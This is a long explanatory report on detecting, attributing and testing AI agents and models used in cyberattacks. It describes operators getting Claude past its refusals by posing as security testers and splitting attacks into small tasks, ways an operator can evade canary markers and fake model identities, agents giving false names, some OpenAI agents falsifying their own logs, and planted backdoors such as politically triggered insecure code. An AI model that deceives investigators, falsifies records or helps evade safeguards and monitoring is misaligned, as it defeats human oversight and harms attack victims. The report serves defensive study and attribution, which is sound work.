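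That is fewer than one potential agent in a million interactions, but the figure is a poor estimate of how many agents were attacking servers. The test detects only agents that obey a stranger's instructions, and developers have been training their models not to. It would have classified an agent that ignored the instructions as a bot or a person. The decoys also covered only one kind of service, and a careful spy would be unlikely to enter one.

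Reworr also worked on a newer design. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) found prompt injection unreliable against leading models such as Claude Opus 5, and observed that an attempt immediately alerts the agent to hostile surroundings. Their decoys get the agent to reveal itself while pursuing its goal. One offers the keys to a set of electrical substations, but first requires the visitor to name its model and write a log entry, a risk assessment and similar notes, as a real company's system might.

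The decoy's owner then has a name and a sample of prose. Agents often give several names, so the method discards placeholders and retired models and takes the first plausible name left. To identify the model from its prose, a program breaks the text into sequences of two to five characters, gives more weight to the rarer ones, and averages them into a vector (a list of numbers). It then picks the known model whose stored vector points in the most similar direction. Using prose alone, the program identified the right model out of 15 in 45% of runs on one decoy and 54% on another, compared with about 7% for guessing. Adding the declared name raised accuracy to between 90% and 92%.

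A separate decoy identified the agent's harness in 92% of runs. It used behavior that the model doesn't control, such as how long the harness waits on a slow request before timing out.

Pasquini and colleagues also told six models to give a false name. The declared name was then right in only 8% of runs, down from 95%. The combined method, which gives a plausible name priority over the prose, was also right in 8%. Accuracy from the prose alone fell only from 81% to 77%. Even when not told to lie, agents gave at least one false name in 32% of runs, often that of an old and familiar model, so a false name is weak evidence that the operator has something to hide.

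Agents can also learn to spot decoys. Pasquini and colleagues cite a test in which an attacking agent recognised common honeypots 97% of the time when its instructions listed what to look for, and 19% without the list. Defenders can respond with better decoys. In *Honeyval* (2026), decoy websites run by a language model held most attacking agents much longer than rule-based decoys did, and largely fooled them. These websites usually cost less to run than the agents. The traps in *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, most of which also don't use prompt injection, protected all 11 practice machines in its tests.

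A decoy mostly identifies the kind of software that has arrived. All the agents in Pasquini and colleagues' experiments had offensive tasks, so the results don't show how a harmless agent that had strayed would behave. OpenAI's agents, which were hunting for credentials in July, would presumably have taken a planted one, as a thief would. Lee still recommends decoys, with good reason, because they turn scattered weak signals into a clear warning that somebody is inside, though the network's owner then has to find out why.

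### What the model's provider sees

A company that offers a model over the internet sees the instructions, the account that sent them, and that account's other targets, none of which the victim sees. It knows less about the victim's side, such as whether the victim agreed to a test. It sees nothing when an operator downloads a model and runs it privately.

The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 is the best-documented case of detecting malicious use from an agent's behavior. The operators, whom Anthropic believes with high confidence to be a Chinese state-sponsored group, used Claude Code to target roughly 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They broke into a handful of them. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving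 from reconnaissance to attack.

Claude's training should have made it refuse to help with the attack. But the operators claimed to be running defensive tests for legitimate security firms, and they divided the attack into small technical jobs that each looked legitimate. The tools were mostly standard open-source ones that real testers use. Although the individual requests, the stated purpose and the software all suggested lawful work, the length of the activity eventually triggered detection in mid-September 2025. Anthropic then spent ten days working out the extent of the attack, banning accounts and warning victims as it went.

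Anthropic argues that the pace, with thousands of requests at the peak and often several per second, proves that the model was working autonomously. A victim could have concluded from the pace only that some program was involved. Anthropic could also see that the model was taking in large amounts of data and producing little text, which fits sorting stolen files better than giving a person advice.

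One case cannot show which signs are useful in general. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched 13,873 observed actions to ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, and gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. Most accounts used Claude for preparation, including 560 that used it to write malware. Only 54 used it for lateral movement, which means moving from one machine to others inside a network. The share of accounts with medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second, though Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise.

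The score adds together the threat the actor poses, how much the model contributed, and the actual or possible damage. Guru and colleagues chose addition over multiplication so that a zero on one factor would not cancel the others. Their example is an inexperienced user who accidentally produces a working worm while experimenting. The user has no malicious intent, but Anthropic would still want to know. A high score is therefore a reason for attention, but it does not establish bad purpose.

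Two traditional measures, technical skill and the number of techniques used, were poor guides to risk. Their correlations with the rest of an account's score were 0.28 and 0.27, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, so either measure would account for less than a tenth of the variation between accounts. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) also reports that the least skilled actors used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. The Chinese group had the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, but several low-risk accounts had used more.

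Lateral movement was the best single marker. Accounts that used Claude for it averaged 56.4 points, against 46.8 for the whole group. Part of this gap probably comes from the scoring, which gives lateral movement a heavy weight. Anthropic expected orchestration to be a more durable sign. Orchestration means the software an attacker builds so that a model can carry out one stage of an attack after another with little human help. It soon became less useful as a sign. By September the company was reporting that every class of attacker it investigated had adopted orchestration, and that anyone could download much of the necessary software.

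A larger limitation is that every account in the study was one Anthropic had already judged malicious, with no comparison group of lawful penetration testers. The data can be used to rank malicious actors by how dangerous they are, but not to show how well any sign separates them from legitimate ones. Hired testers also move laterally, and may well use an orchestrated agent to do it.

Even the account does not reliably identify the person using it. In one of the ShinyHunters cases, an attacker stole a company's AI access key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The provider's records would have pointed to the company, which was itself a victim.

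### When the filters stopped the defenders

Providers also use automatic filters to block requests that look like attacks. In July, these filters caused commercial models to refuse Hugging Face's forensic work, because reconstructing the intrusion meant submitting large quantities of the attacker's actual commands and malicious code. A filter that examines the text has little other evidence of whether the sender is an attacker or an investigator.

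Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which did in hours what would usually have taken days. Running it in-house also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Hugging Face complained that usage policies had restrained it but not the attacker, but added that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on commercial models.

The espionage campaign is the best argument for strict filters. Its operators told Claude that they were defenders, and Claude accepted the claim. A filter that let Hugging Face's staff through on their word would presumably have let the operators through too. Trusting an attacker by mistake is also worse than delaying a defender, because the attacker may get into a government agency. OpenAI maintains in its technical report that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the Hugging Face intrusion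 as unsafe.

The companies were also under political pressure. Fortune (2026) reports that in June the Trump administration used export controls to block distribution of two Anthropic models, after hearing that someone had found a way around the cyber safeguards on one of them. The administration also initially asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 Sol until the company could give assurances about its safeguards. David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser, drew the opposite lesson from the events in July and said that the guardrails had "impaired defensive security". He saw no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones perform without difficulty.

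Sacks has a point that the limits are uneven. TechInformed describes a May 2026 paper in which six of eight leading models almost never refused offensive security tasks. If that is typical, an attacker refused by one provider can often use another. In that case, strict filters help most when the strictest provider's model is much better than its rivals', and they harm defenders who haven't arranged another way to get help.

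The main proposal for easing the conflict is to check who is asking. OpenAI started a programme to do this in February 2026, and announced in April, in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), that it would grow to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI reasoned that the risk depends on the user as well as the model. Diana Kelley, a security executive quoted in SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*, was therefore not quite right when she complained after the intrusion that no leading provider offered legitimate responders a verified way past the filters. But The Record reports that OpenAI brought Hugging Face into its programme only after the incident, so the company evidently lacked that access when it needed it.

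Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three levels since October. The lowest covers incident response and malware analysis, and is open to organisations and to individuals with a government identity document. The second is required for authorised penetration testing. The third covers tests of systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government. Anthropic forbids some requests at every level, including extortion and anything with a stated malicious intent.

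Anthropic aims to decide on applications for the lowest level of access within two days, which is slow in an emergency. Lee estimates that the July intrusion lasted about four days, so a company has to apply before it needs the access. Most members must also let Anthropic retain their data, which will deter victims whose logs are full of live passwords. Lee advises having an open-weight model tested and ready in any case.

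Verification establishes who applicants are and what work they normally do, but not what they will do next. Anyone who steals a verified account also gains its privileges, which is presumably one reason Anthropic requires members to replace their access keys at least every seven days. A small testing firm can qualify for the second level with a year-old business registration, public information about its services, two certified testers and a redacted document or client reference from recent work. A state willing to run a front company could probably supply all of these. Even verified customers remain under observation, since Anthropic says it retains members' data to monitor misuse.

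## Tracing an agent to its operator and its model

A vendor (the company that serves a model) can monitor its own customers, but the victim of an attack usually doesn't know which vendor to ask. Attribution means working out which system, operator or developer is behind an action. For an AI agent, this takes five steps: from the action to a machine, from the machine to the agent running on it, from the agent to its model, from the model to an account with the vendor, and from the account to a person. Different parties hold the records needed for these steps.

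| Link | Who holds the record | Where the chain breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Action to machine | The victim has the address the traffic came from, and a hosting company knows who rents it | The attacker rented the machine under a false name, or broke into somebody else's |
| Machine to agent | Whoever controls the machine | The victim sees only the traffic |
| Agent to model | The operator and the vendor | The victim has to infer the model from what the agent writes and does |
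| Model to account | The vendor | The operator runs an open-weight model privately, so no vendor has a record |
| Account to person | The vendor and payment companies | Somebody stole the account or opened it under a false name |

As Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Who Owns This Agent?*, investigators can already trace an agent all the way to its operator and model in a single case by combining server logs, payment trails and legal orders. But each inquiry needs help from several organisations, and agents can cause incidents faster than investigators can arrange that help. In July, Hugging Face's evidence led to OpenAI only after the two companies compared their findings.

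### What the attacking machine gives away

The contents of an attacking machine are usually more informative than its address. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex log the instructions they receive, and Cisco's security research group, Talos, has collected many of these logs from machines that attackers used. The logs can show what an operator wanted in the operator's own words. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), the hackers had exposed them by accident, so an investigator can't count on finding any. Pasquini and colleagues mention a similar case in which an attacker left session logs and configuration files exposed, and Unit 42 learned from them that the attacker was using a DeepSeek model and a harness called Hermes Agent.

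Victims who can't access the machine running the agent have to work from its traffic. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) tells web agents apart by the timing of their requests, the technical details of their connections and their behaviour in the browser.

### Signed requests

An honest operator can spare a website this work by having the agent identify itself. Bots have traditionally done so in the user-agent string, a line of text sent with each request that anyone can fake. Web Bot Auth, a draft internet standard, adds a cryptographic signature. The agent's provider makes signatures with a private key, which it keeps secret, and anyone can check them with the matching public key.

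Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the procedure. The provider publishes its public key at a web address it controls. When the agent requests a page, it signs a short list of items, normally including the site's name, the key's address, and the signature's start and expiry times. Meunier and Major recommend that a signature last no more than 24 hours. The site fetches the key from the listed address, or uses a copy it stored on an earlier visit, and checks the signature against it. If the signature is valid, the site can admit, limit or block the agent based on that address.

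A valid signature proves that somebody holding a key from that address signed those items. Meunier and Major state that the signature does not establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign, or whether anyone authorised the request. An operator with a bad reputation can abandon one address and set up another. The protocol is meant for honest operators who want sites to recognise their agents. It presumably would not have helped Hugging Face in July, when OpenAI's agents were working through other people's machines and had no reason to sign.

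A site that checks signatures carelessly can also misidentify who sent a request. If the signature covers only the site's name and the key's address, anyone who observes the request can reuse the signature for a different request to the same site until it expires. A site that stores keys without recording which address each one came from can also attribute one party's request to another, and the wrongly named party could neither detect nor stop this.

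Large companies adopted Web Bot Auth before it had much official standing. According to Crawlbase (2026), Cloudflare, which protects many websites, introduced it in July 2025. CHEQ reports that Shopify announced in May 2026 that it signs its bots and agents, and that Google began signing in June. According to Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory*, OpenAI signs its agent traffic, Amazon's service for running agents signs by default, and Cloudflare, Vercel and Akamai check signatures. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, approved its first draft on 1 September (IETF, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, 2026). Lumar still calls the method "niche on the open web", so for now a missing signature is hardly any evidence against an agent.

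### Recognising the model

An attacker's agent is unlikely to sign anything, but an investigator may be able to recognise its model and so learn which vendor to approach.

A model is easiest to identify when the investigator can question it. *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* (2026) cites a tool called LLMmap that identifies 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy using eight prepared questions. It also cites a classifier that used ordinary answers to tell five chat systems apart with 97.1% accuracy. Formatting alone, such as headings and bullet points, gave 73.1% accuracy.

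The victim of an attack can seldom question the attacker's model, so Pasquini and colleagues built decoys that make the agent write something. Other methods rely on what the agent does anyway. *Known By Their Actions* (2026) used a script in the web page to record browsing agents' clicks, scrolls and keypresses, and identified which of 14 models was driving an agent, with an F1 score of up to 96%. (F1 combines the share of a model's visits that the method catches with the share of its identifications that are right.) Pasquini and colleagues also describe Trace, which named the right model family in 98% of sessions from the commands an agent ran on a decoy. But Trace had only seven models to choose from, each from a different family, and they all attacked the same practice target.

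Accuracy falls in less controlled conditions. In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested their method on text about unfamiliar subjects from model versions it had not seen. It identified the right source 74% of the time, nine percentage points better than the best alternative. Models from the same family are even harder to tell apart. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026), where guessing between two such models would be right half the time, the strongest method was right 92% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, but only 62% for two sizes of Qwen, Alibaba's model.

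Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, asked leading models who had written a text, without giving them a list of candidates. The texts were stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 companies. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right company for 99.8% of the texts by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models, but for only 35% of those from the other eight companies. It named the exact model 11% of the time, but only once in 1,792 texts for models released in 2026.

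Three of the models that Desai and colleagues tested wrongly attributed to Claude at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, two Chinese open-weight models. Desai and colleagues think this fits reports that Chinese companies have trained models on Claude's output, a practice called distillation. An investigator who trusted the result would ask Anthropic to search its logs, and the search would find nothing. Operators can also download these models and run them privately, so identifying a model by its style is least reliable where there may be no vendor account to check the result against.

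The prose classifier that Pasquini and colleagues built always picks the closest model it knows, so it will misidentify any model it has never seen, perhaps one that criminals have modified. Even a correct identification doesn't show which of the model's customers is operating the agent.

### Marking what the agent reads

Even the vendor whose model the agent uses doesn't know which of its many sessions caused the harm. Chocron and colleagues propose finding the session by placing a marker, which they call a canary, where the agent will read it. The agent sends what it reads to its model, so the marker ends up in the vendor's logs.

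An authority, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team, acts for the victim. If the agent answers messages, as a scam chatbot does, the authority can put the marker in a message. Otherwise, the authority has to predict where the agent will go next and leave the marker there, for example in a file that raises an alert when something opens it. The authority notes the time and sends each participating vendor the marker and a narrow period to search. Each vendor checks the sessions active in that period and ranks the matches. It can then warn or suspend an account, or pass the result to the authority for investigation.

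A unique piece of text is enough to trace an agent when its operator isn't trying to evade the search, for example because the operator is careless or somebody has hijacked the agent. Chocron and colleagues give the example of a reference code in a support message, RMA-7T4Q19. In their tests, a simple text search found every code that reached the model. Some agents summarise a web page before the main model sees it, which can remove the code. When a language model did the summarising, the visible codes for which they report results still got through more than 60% of the time.

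A hostile operator can defeat this by rewording everything the agent reads before sending it to the vendor. Chocron and colleagues therefore developed a second kind of marker, a combination of ordinary properties that survive rewording, such as a caller's mood, the topic or a habit of speech. The authority draws up a list of *n* properties, secretly picks *k* of them at random, and works them into the material. The vendor counts a session as a match if a trained classifier detects at least *m* of the *k* in it.

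The operator is kept from evading the check by the secrecy of the draw. The list for conversations had 30 properties. Suppose the authority picks five and the vendor requires three. The operator then has to remove at least three of the five (*k* − *m* + 1) without knowing which five were picked, and would have to remove 28 of the 30 (*n* − *m* + 1) to be certain of escaping. Chocron and colleagues choose properties that the agent needs for its work, so removing them should also make it worse at that work.

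They tested markers of five properties on three kinds of agent and against operators with different amounts of knowledge:

| Kind of agent | Properties required | Found, no evasion | Found, operator rewords everything | Found, operator knows the list and rewrites each listed property | Unmarked sessions or pages wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
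| Conversation | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

General rewording did little to reduce detection except in conversations. An operator who knew the list of properties was much better at evading detection there, probably because a short message shows each property only once or twice, while a web page repeats its purpose in headings, menus and text. Using more properties helps the vendor. In a separate test with nine properties, the vendor still found 84.7% of conversations after targeted rewriting, down from 100%. The rewriting also more than doubled the length of the messages and removed 28% of the names and 27% of the numbers, which would be a serious handicap for a scammer.

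An operator who also knows the vendor's threshold can prevent a match by discarding anything with enough of the listed properties to be a possible marker. But ordinary material has those properties too. At one setting the operator would have discarded 84% of unmarked conversations, and at other settings 46% of unmarked web pages and 43% of unmarked hacking sessions.

False matches are a bigger problem than the detection rates suggest. If a vendor had 10,000 conversations open during the search period, a false-match rate of 1.5% would put about 150 innocent ones on the list with the guilty one. A stricter rule that requires six of the nine properties to match cuts the false-match rate to 0.2%, or about 20 innocent conversations, but finds only 79% of marked ones even without evasion. Either list gives an investigator a starting point but is far from enough to justify an accusation. Repeating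 the process with new markers should shorten the list if the agent stays in contact long enough.

The results also come from fairly artificial conditions. The conversations were synthetic, and the hacking agent ran on a small model and attacked practice websites. Chocron and colleagues had only 150 unmarked hacking sessions for estimating false matches. They acknowledge that their marked web and hacking examples were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made detection easier.

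Even if the method worked as well on a real vendor's logs, it would cover open-weight models only when a hosting company serves them to customers, not when an operator runs them on private machines. It also depends on the vendor being honest. In July OpenAI was both vendor and operator, so Hugging Face would have been asking the responsible company to search its own records. OpenAI did come forward, but a dishonest vendor could claim to have found nothing.

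### When the trail leads to the wrong person

A false flag is evidence that somebody plants to make one party's action look like another's. A trail can also lead to an innocent person without anyone intending it, as happened with a software developer's copy of Claude Code.

In June 2026 OALABS, a malware research group, published *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*. A friend of the group had found an intruder on a server and downloaded the intruder's working directory, which held more than 1,000 sessions with Claude Code and Codex and evidence of break-ins at 14 or more companies. The intruder had copied Claude Code onto the server instead of installing it, and the copy's earliest sessions belonged to a developer who had used it to design websites.

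OALABS put the sessions in order and found that someone had broken into the developer's machine on 2 February 2026. On 16 February the attacker copied everything to another server, and from then on one installation contained both people's work. SlashGear's *AI Let An Amateur Hacker Breach 14 Companies With Incredibly Simple Prompts* reports that the developer was Czech. According to HEAL Security's *Hackers Using Claude and OpenAI’s Codex for Exploitation, and Data Exfiltration Activities*, the attacker's copies of Claude installations included login tokens.

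An investigator for one of the 14 companies could have traced the attack through the company's logs to a server belonging to OALABS's friend, and found a Claude installation there containing months of a developer's work. If the attacker had used the copied tokens, Anthropic's records would also have pointed to the developer's account. These accurate findings would together have implicated an innocent person. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports that the same directory contained several other stolen installations, so the attacker probably wanted free access to Claude more than a scapegoat.

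The logs also contained a different full name, along with a location and education, in a résumé the attacker had asked Claude to help edit. OALABS at first suspected that the résumé was a plant, which was reasonable because a false one is easy to leave behind. But the attacker had also confirmed a home internet address in Addis Ababa while asking for help investigating a suspected break-in on one of their own servers. From this and other evidence, OALABS concluded that the attacker was probably a young man living there. The address is stronger evidence than the résumé because it came up in the course of other work, though a patient impostor could fake that too.

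The attacker's purpose was easier to establish. The attacker described the work to Claude as an authorised security test, but in one prompt asked it to estimate how much ransom the stolen data might bring. Claude ranked the victims in a report titled "Goldmine", and a real tester has no use for such a ranking.

Stolen access is common enough that investigators should expect it. In October 2026 an intruder broke into a service run by OpenCode, which makes a popular coding agent, and may have taken customers' keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* reports that the breach affected 1.4% of the service's users. The security company Aikido found a software package that steals login tokens for Codex, including one that doesn't expire, so a thief could impersonate the account's owner indefinitely. A vendor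 that traces an attack to an account still has to determine whether its owner was using it, for instance by checking for a sudden change in location or type of work.

An operator can also mislead investigators by telling an agent to claim to be a different model. Agents that give a false name without being told to often give an outdated one, and Pasquini and colleagues found that only about 1% of the names agents declared belonged to another current model in the test. An agent that names a current rival but writes like a different model is therefore more suspicious than one that gives an outdated name. Logs call for similar caution because some of OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their own records in July.

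When somebody has hijacked an agent through prompt injection, tracing can correctly identify the account's owner even though the owner intended no harm. The vendor's logs help here because they record what the model read, which should include the planted instruction. The investigator would find the right session by searching the logs for a marker.

### Should agents have to identify themselves?

Tang and Saadé (2026), in *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem*, recommend mechanisms for tracing agents' identities and actions across systems and over time, including what each agent had permission to do, though they don't go as far as requiring every agent to carry an identity. They argue that investigators need these mechanisms most when several agents work together, because the investigators then have to reconstruct how authority passed from one agent to the next.

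The main objection is privacy, because a permanent identity could let websites connect what an agent reads, buys and asks on a person's behalf. If a large provider signs for millions of customers, a site learns only which provider sent the agent. But someone who runs an agent independently and signs with a personal key would be recognisable at every site the agent visited. Web Bot Auth is designed to let a site recognise a returning party, and it offers no anonymous alternative.

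Signing is voluntary under the draft standard, but websites can make it compulsory in practice by refusing unsigned visitors. Crawlbase, which sells web-scraping tools and so has an interest in open access, says the web is already splitting into signed and unsigned lanes. It points out that Cloudflare introduced signature checks on the same day it began blocking AI crawlers by default and started testing a system for charging them.

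Chocron and colleagues offer their protocol as an alternative that doesn't require agents to have a standing identity or be registered in advance. The vendor searches only after an authorised request, which it records for later audit, and the authority doesn't see unrelated sessions. This answers much of the privacy objection, but the vendor still has to keep logs that link sessions to accounts, and scan many innocent sessions in each search. A government could also misuse the method by putting a marker on a dissident's website to find out whose agents read it, and the only protection would be the vendor's willingness to refuse.

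Even if online anonymity is disappearing, a compulsory identity would still expose people who haven't published much. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.2, given a single text each time, could name the author of 55% of about 15,000 confidential peer reviews from a 2020 conference and the username behind 31% of recent Reddit comments. But this works mainly for people who have already published a lot. The finding supports limiting how long vendors keep their logs more than it supports compulsory identity, since removing the account name from a log may not hide who wrote the prompts.

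Compulsory identity would also do little to catch the people it is aimed at. A criminal can run an agent on a stolen account, and a hostile state can register one through a front company. Voluntary signing, with vendor searches that require legal approval, would give investigators most of the benefit while intruding less on everyone else's privacy.

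## Testing a model for hidden behaviour

A buyer considering a model that answers ordinary questions well wants to know, before any incident, whether somebody has planted a behaviour in it that will appear later. According to *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026), someone who downloads a model from a public site usually has only black-box access in practice, with no training data or original weights to check it against, and doesn't know what the trigger might be.

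### Matched prompts

The tester starts by guessing what a malicious developer would want. For example, a government that distrusts a foreign supplier might suspect that the supplier's model writes less secure code for government agencies. The tester would then measure security flaws and treat an agency's name as a possible trigger. To do this, the tester writes pairs of prompts that ask for the same code but differ in whether they mention the agency. If the code is consistently less secure when the agency is mentioned, the mention is the likely cause.

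The tester has to repeat each prompt many times, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Suppose a model writes insecure code 19% of the time without the trigger and 27% of the time with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the tester would need more than 400 answers with the trigger and as many without it. This assumes the usual statistical standard, which allows a false alarm one time in 20. False alarms add up when the tester tries many triggers. Someone who tries 100 harmless wordings at that standard should expect about five to look suspicious, and has to retest those on fresh prompts.

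### Insecure code from DeepSeek-R1

The security company CrowdStrike used this method on DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model released in January 2025, and reported the results in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). CrowdStrike ran the model itself, so any filters on DeepSeek's app could not affect the answers.

The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks and 121 versions of the model's standing instructions. Each version described whoever the code was for, such as "a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan", and none of the descriptions was relevant to the tasks. They sent every combination to the model five times, giving 250 answers per version and 30,250 in total. A second language model scored the security of each answer. It was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code, judged against a person's separate scores for 85 of the answers.

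CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 produced vulnerable code 19% of the time when the instructions had no added description. The rate rose to 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. The code was also significantly less secure when the instructions mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans. The model refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always agreed.

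In a follow-up, the researchers asked the model for a complete website for a Uyghur group. The model built one with a sign-up form and an administrator's page, but anyone could open that page without logging in. Each time the researchers repeated the request, the website had severe flaws. A website for a football fan club also had some flaws, but they were much milder.

The Tibet figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Of 250 answers, 68 were vulnerable, compared with about 48 per 250 for the plain wording. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 3% of the time, so a few such gaps among 120 wordings would be unsurprising. The overall pattern is more convincing, because the flaws were associated with subjects that are politically sensitive in China, and a smaller model trained on R1's answers often had a stronger form of the same bias. Chance is also very unlikely to explain a refusal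 rate of 45%.

### Sabotage or side effect

CrowdStrike says it doesn't have enough information to explain the result. One possibility is that DeepSeek deliberately trained the model to give worse code to people the Chinese government regards as enemies. This would explain who received the worse code.

The insecure code could instead be a side effect of political training. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values" and prohibit content that could undermine national unity. DeepSeek may have trained its model to comply, and the model may have learned to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something bad, which could then have affected its code. This would be an example of emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated areas. CrowdStrike finds this explanation plausible and thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek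 trained the model specifically to write insecure code.

The details also suggest that a side effect is more likely than sabotage. A saboteur would want flaws that a reviewer might miss, but one of R1's flawed answers was not valid code in the language requested. Refusing almost half of the requests for code for Falun Gong would also send the supposed victims to another model. The refusals, however, look like the result of deliberate training. R1's written reasoning sometimes described Falun Gong as a sensitive group but still set out a detailed plan for the code, and R1 then replied with a one-line refusal.

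Some of CrowdStrike's prompts requested code for an organisation "run by the Islamic State", which nearly everyone condemns. If that phrase raised the rate of flaws as much as mentioning Tibet did, a general association with bad things would be a better explanation than hostility to Beijing's opponents. The November report does not give the rate for that phrase.

A buyer may not need to know which explanation is right. OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025), which records an earlier CrowdStrike experiment, classifies the case as an AI incident because of the indirect harm from the flawed code, whatever DeepSeek intended.

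### What the US government tested

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models in September 2025. CAISI found that agents built on the most secure of the three were 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they read. With a common jailbreak, that model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, while the American models answered 8%. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

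Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the results showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". But CAISI described weaknesses and risks in its announcement, and did not claim that DeepSeek had planted a backdoor or weakened its models on purpose. Weak safeguards are poor evidence of sabotage because anyone can exploit them, including China's rivals, and a developer that spent little on security would get the same results. The political narratives are more likely to be deliberate, given the Chinese rules, though a model could also pick them up from its training data.

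CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers the Chinese model that Hugging Face used to analyse the July intrusion. None of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on the model, and it appeared more robust than other Chinese open-weight models. It refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it refused none of ten exploit-development tasks that had no stated malicious purpose. The assessment's stated scope was capabilities, security and safeguards, so a good result doesn't show that the model has no backdoor. CAISI has also evaluated two Chinese models called Kimi. It found Kimi K2 Thinking highly censored in Chinese and measured how well Kimi K3 could develop exploits.

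CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on its own servers and warned that the developer's online service might give different results. A buyer who plans to use a supplier's online service therefore has to test that service and retest it after updates.

### How many tests are enough?

CrowdStrike acknowledged that political biases were fairly easy to anticipate. A tester without a good guess about the trigger has to send many varied inputs and hope that one contains it.

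Suppose a trigger appears in a fraction *p* of inputs. The chance that *n* independent random inputs all lack it is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of meeting it at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If a trigger appears once in a million inputs, 100,000 random tests have only about a 10% chance of including it.

A tester who has found nothing can also work out how common a trigger could still be. The usual approach is to find the trigger rate *p* at which *n* tests in a row would all be clean only 5% of the time, by solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. The solution is the 95% upper bound on the trigger rate, and it is close to 3/*n* when *p* is small.

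| Random tests | Chance of meeting a one-in-a-million trigger | Upper bound on the trigger's frequency if no test finds it |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 3 in 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 3 in 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 3 in 1,000,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 95% | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Even after 100,000 clean tests, a service that handles a million requests a day could produce up to 30 triggered answers daily. The calculation also assumes the tester would recognise the bad behaviour every time. That is reasonable if the model suddenly praises a dictator, but not if it writes slightly worse code, as R1 did.

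More seriously, the bound applies only to inputs like those in the test. A malicious developer would prefer a trigger that testers rarely use but the intended victim uses often, such as the name of an internal project.

### A mathematical limit on black-box testing

In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) worked out how this mismatch affects a tester's estimate. The mismatch can arise without malice. In one of Srivastava's examples, developers test a self-driving car mostly in dry weather, and somebody then drives it in a snowy region.

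Srivastava imagines a model with a hidden switch. The switch is on for a fraction *ε* of test inputs and a larger fraction *δ* of inputs in real use. When it is off, the model behaves exactly like a safe one. *L* is the difference in average harm between the two settings, on a scale from 0 to 1. After *m* random tests, the tester estimates how much harm the model will do in use. Srivastava proves that for any method of estimation, the average error in the worst case is at least

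(*δL*/4)(1 − *ε*)^*m*.

Suppose the switch is on for one test input in a million but 10% of real inputs, and always causes the maximum harm when on. After 100,000 tests, there is a 90% chance that the tester has seen nothing that distinguishes this model from a safe one. The true difference in harm is 10 percentage points, and the formula gives an average error of at least 2.3 points for one of the two models.

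A tester can also choose each question based on the earlier answers. Srivastava shows that this doesn't help in the worst case, when the triggers follow no pattern, because *m* questions still have at most an *mε* chance of finding one. But in that proof the triggers are as rare in real use as in testing, so the guaranteed error is tiny, at most *εL*/4. The proof therefore doesn't show that the tester will overlook much harm.

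Another proof covers triggers that occur often in use but are practically impossible for a tester to find. It relies on someone where the model is used having a secret that the tester lacks, and on standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions.

These results apply to the worst models one could construct, and Srivastava acknowledges they don't show that ordinary trained models are like this. The main proofs also require the model to show no trace of the switch while it is off. A tester with a good guess can do much better than random testing, because the trigger will appear often in prompts based on that guess. In practice, the difficulty of testing therefore depends on how well real backdoors stay hidden.

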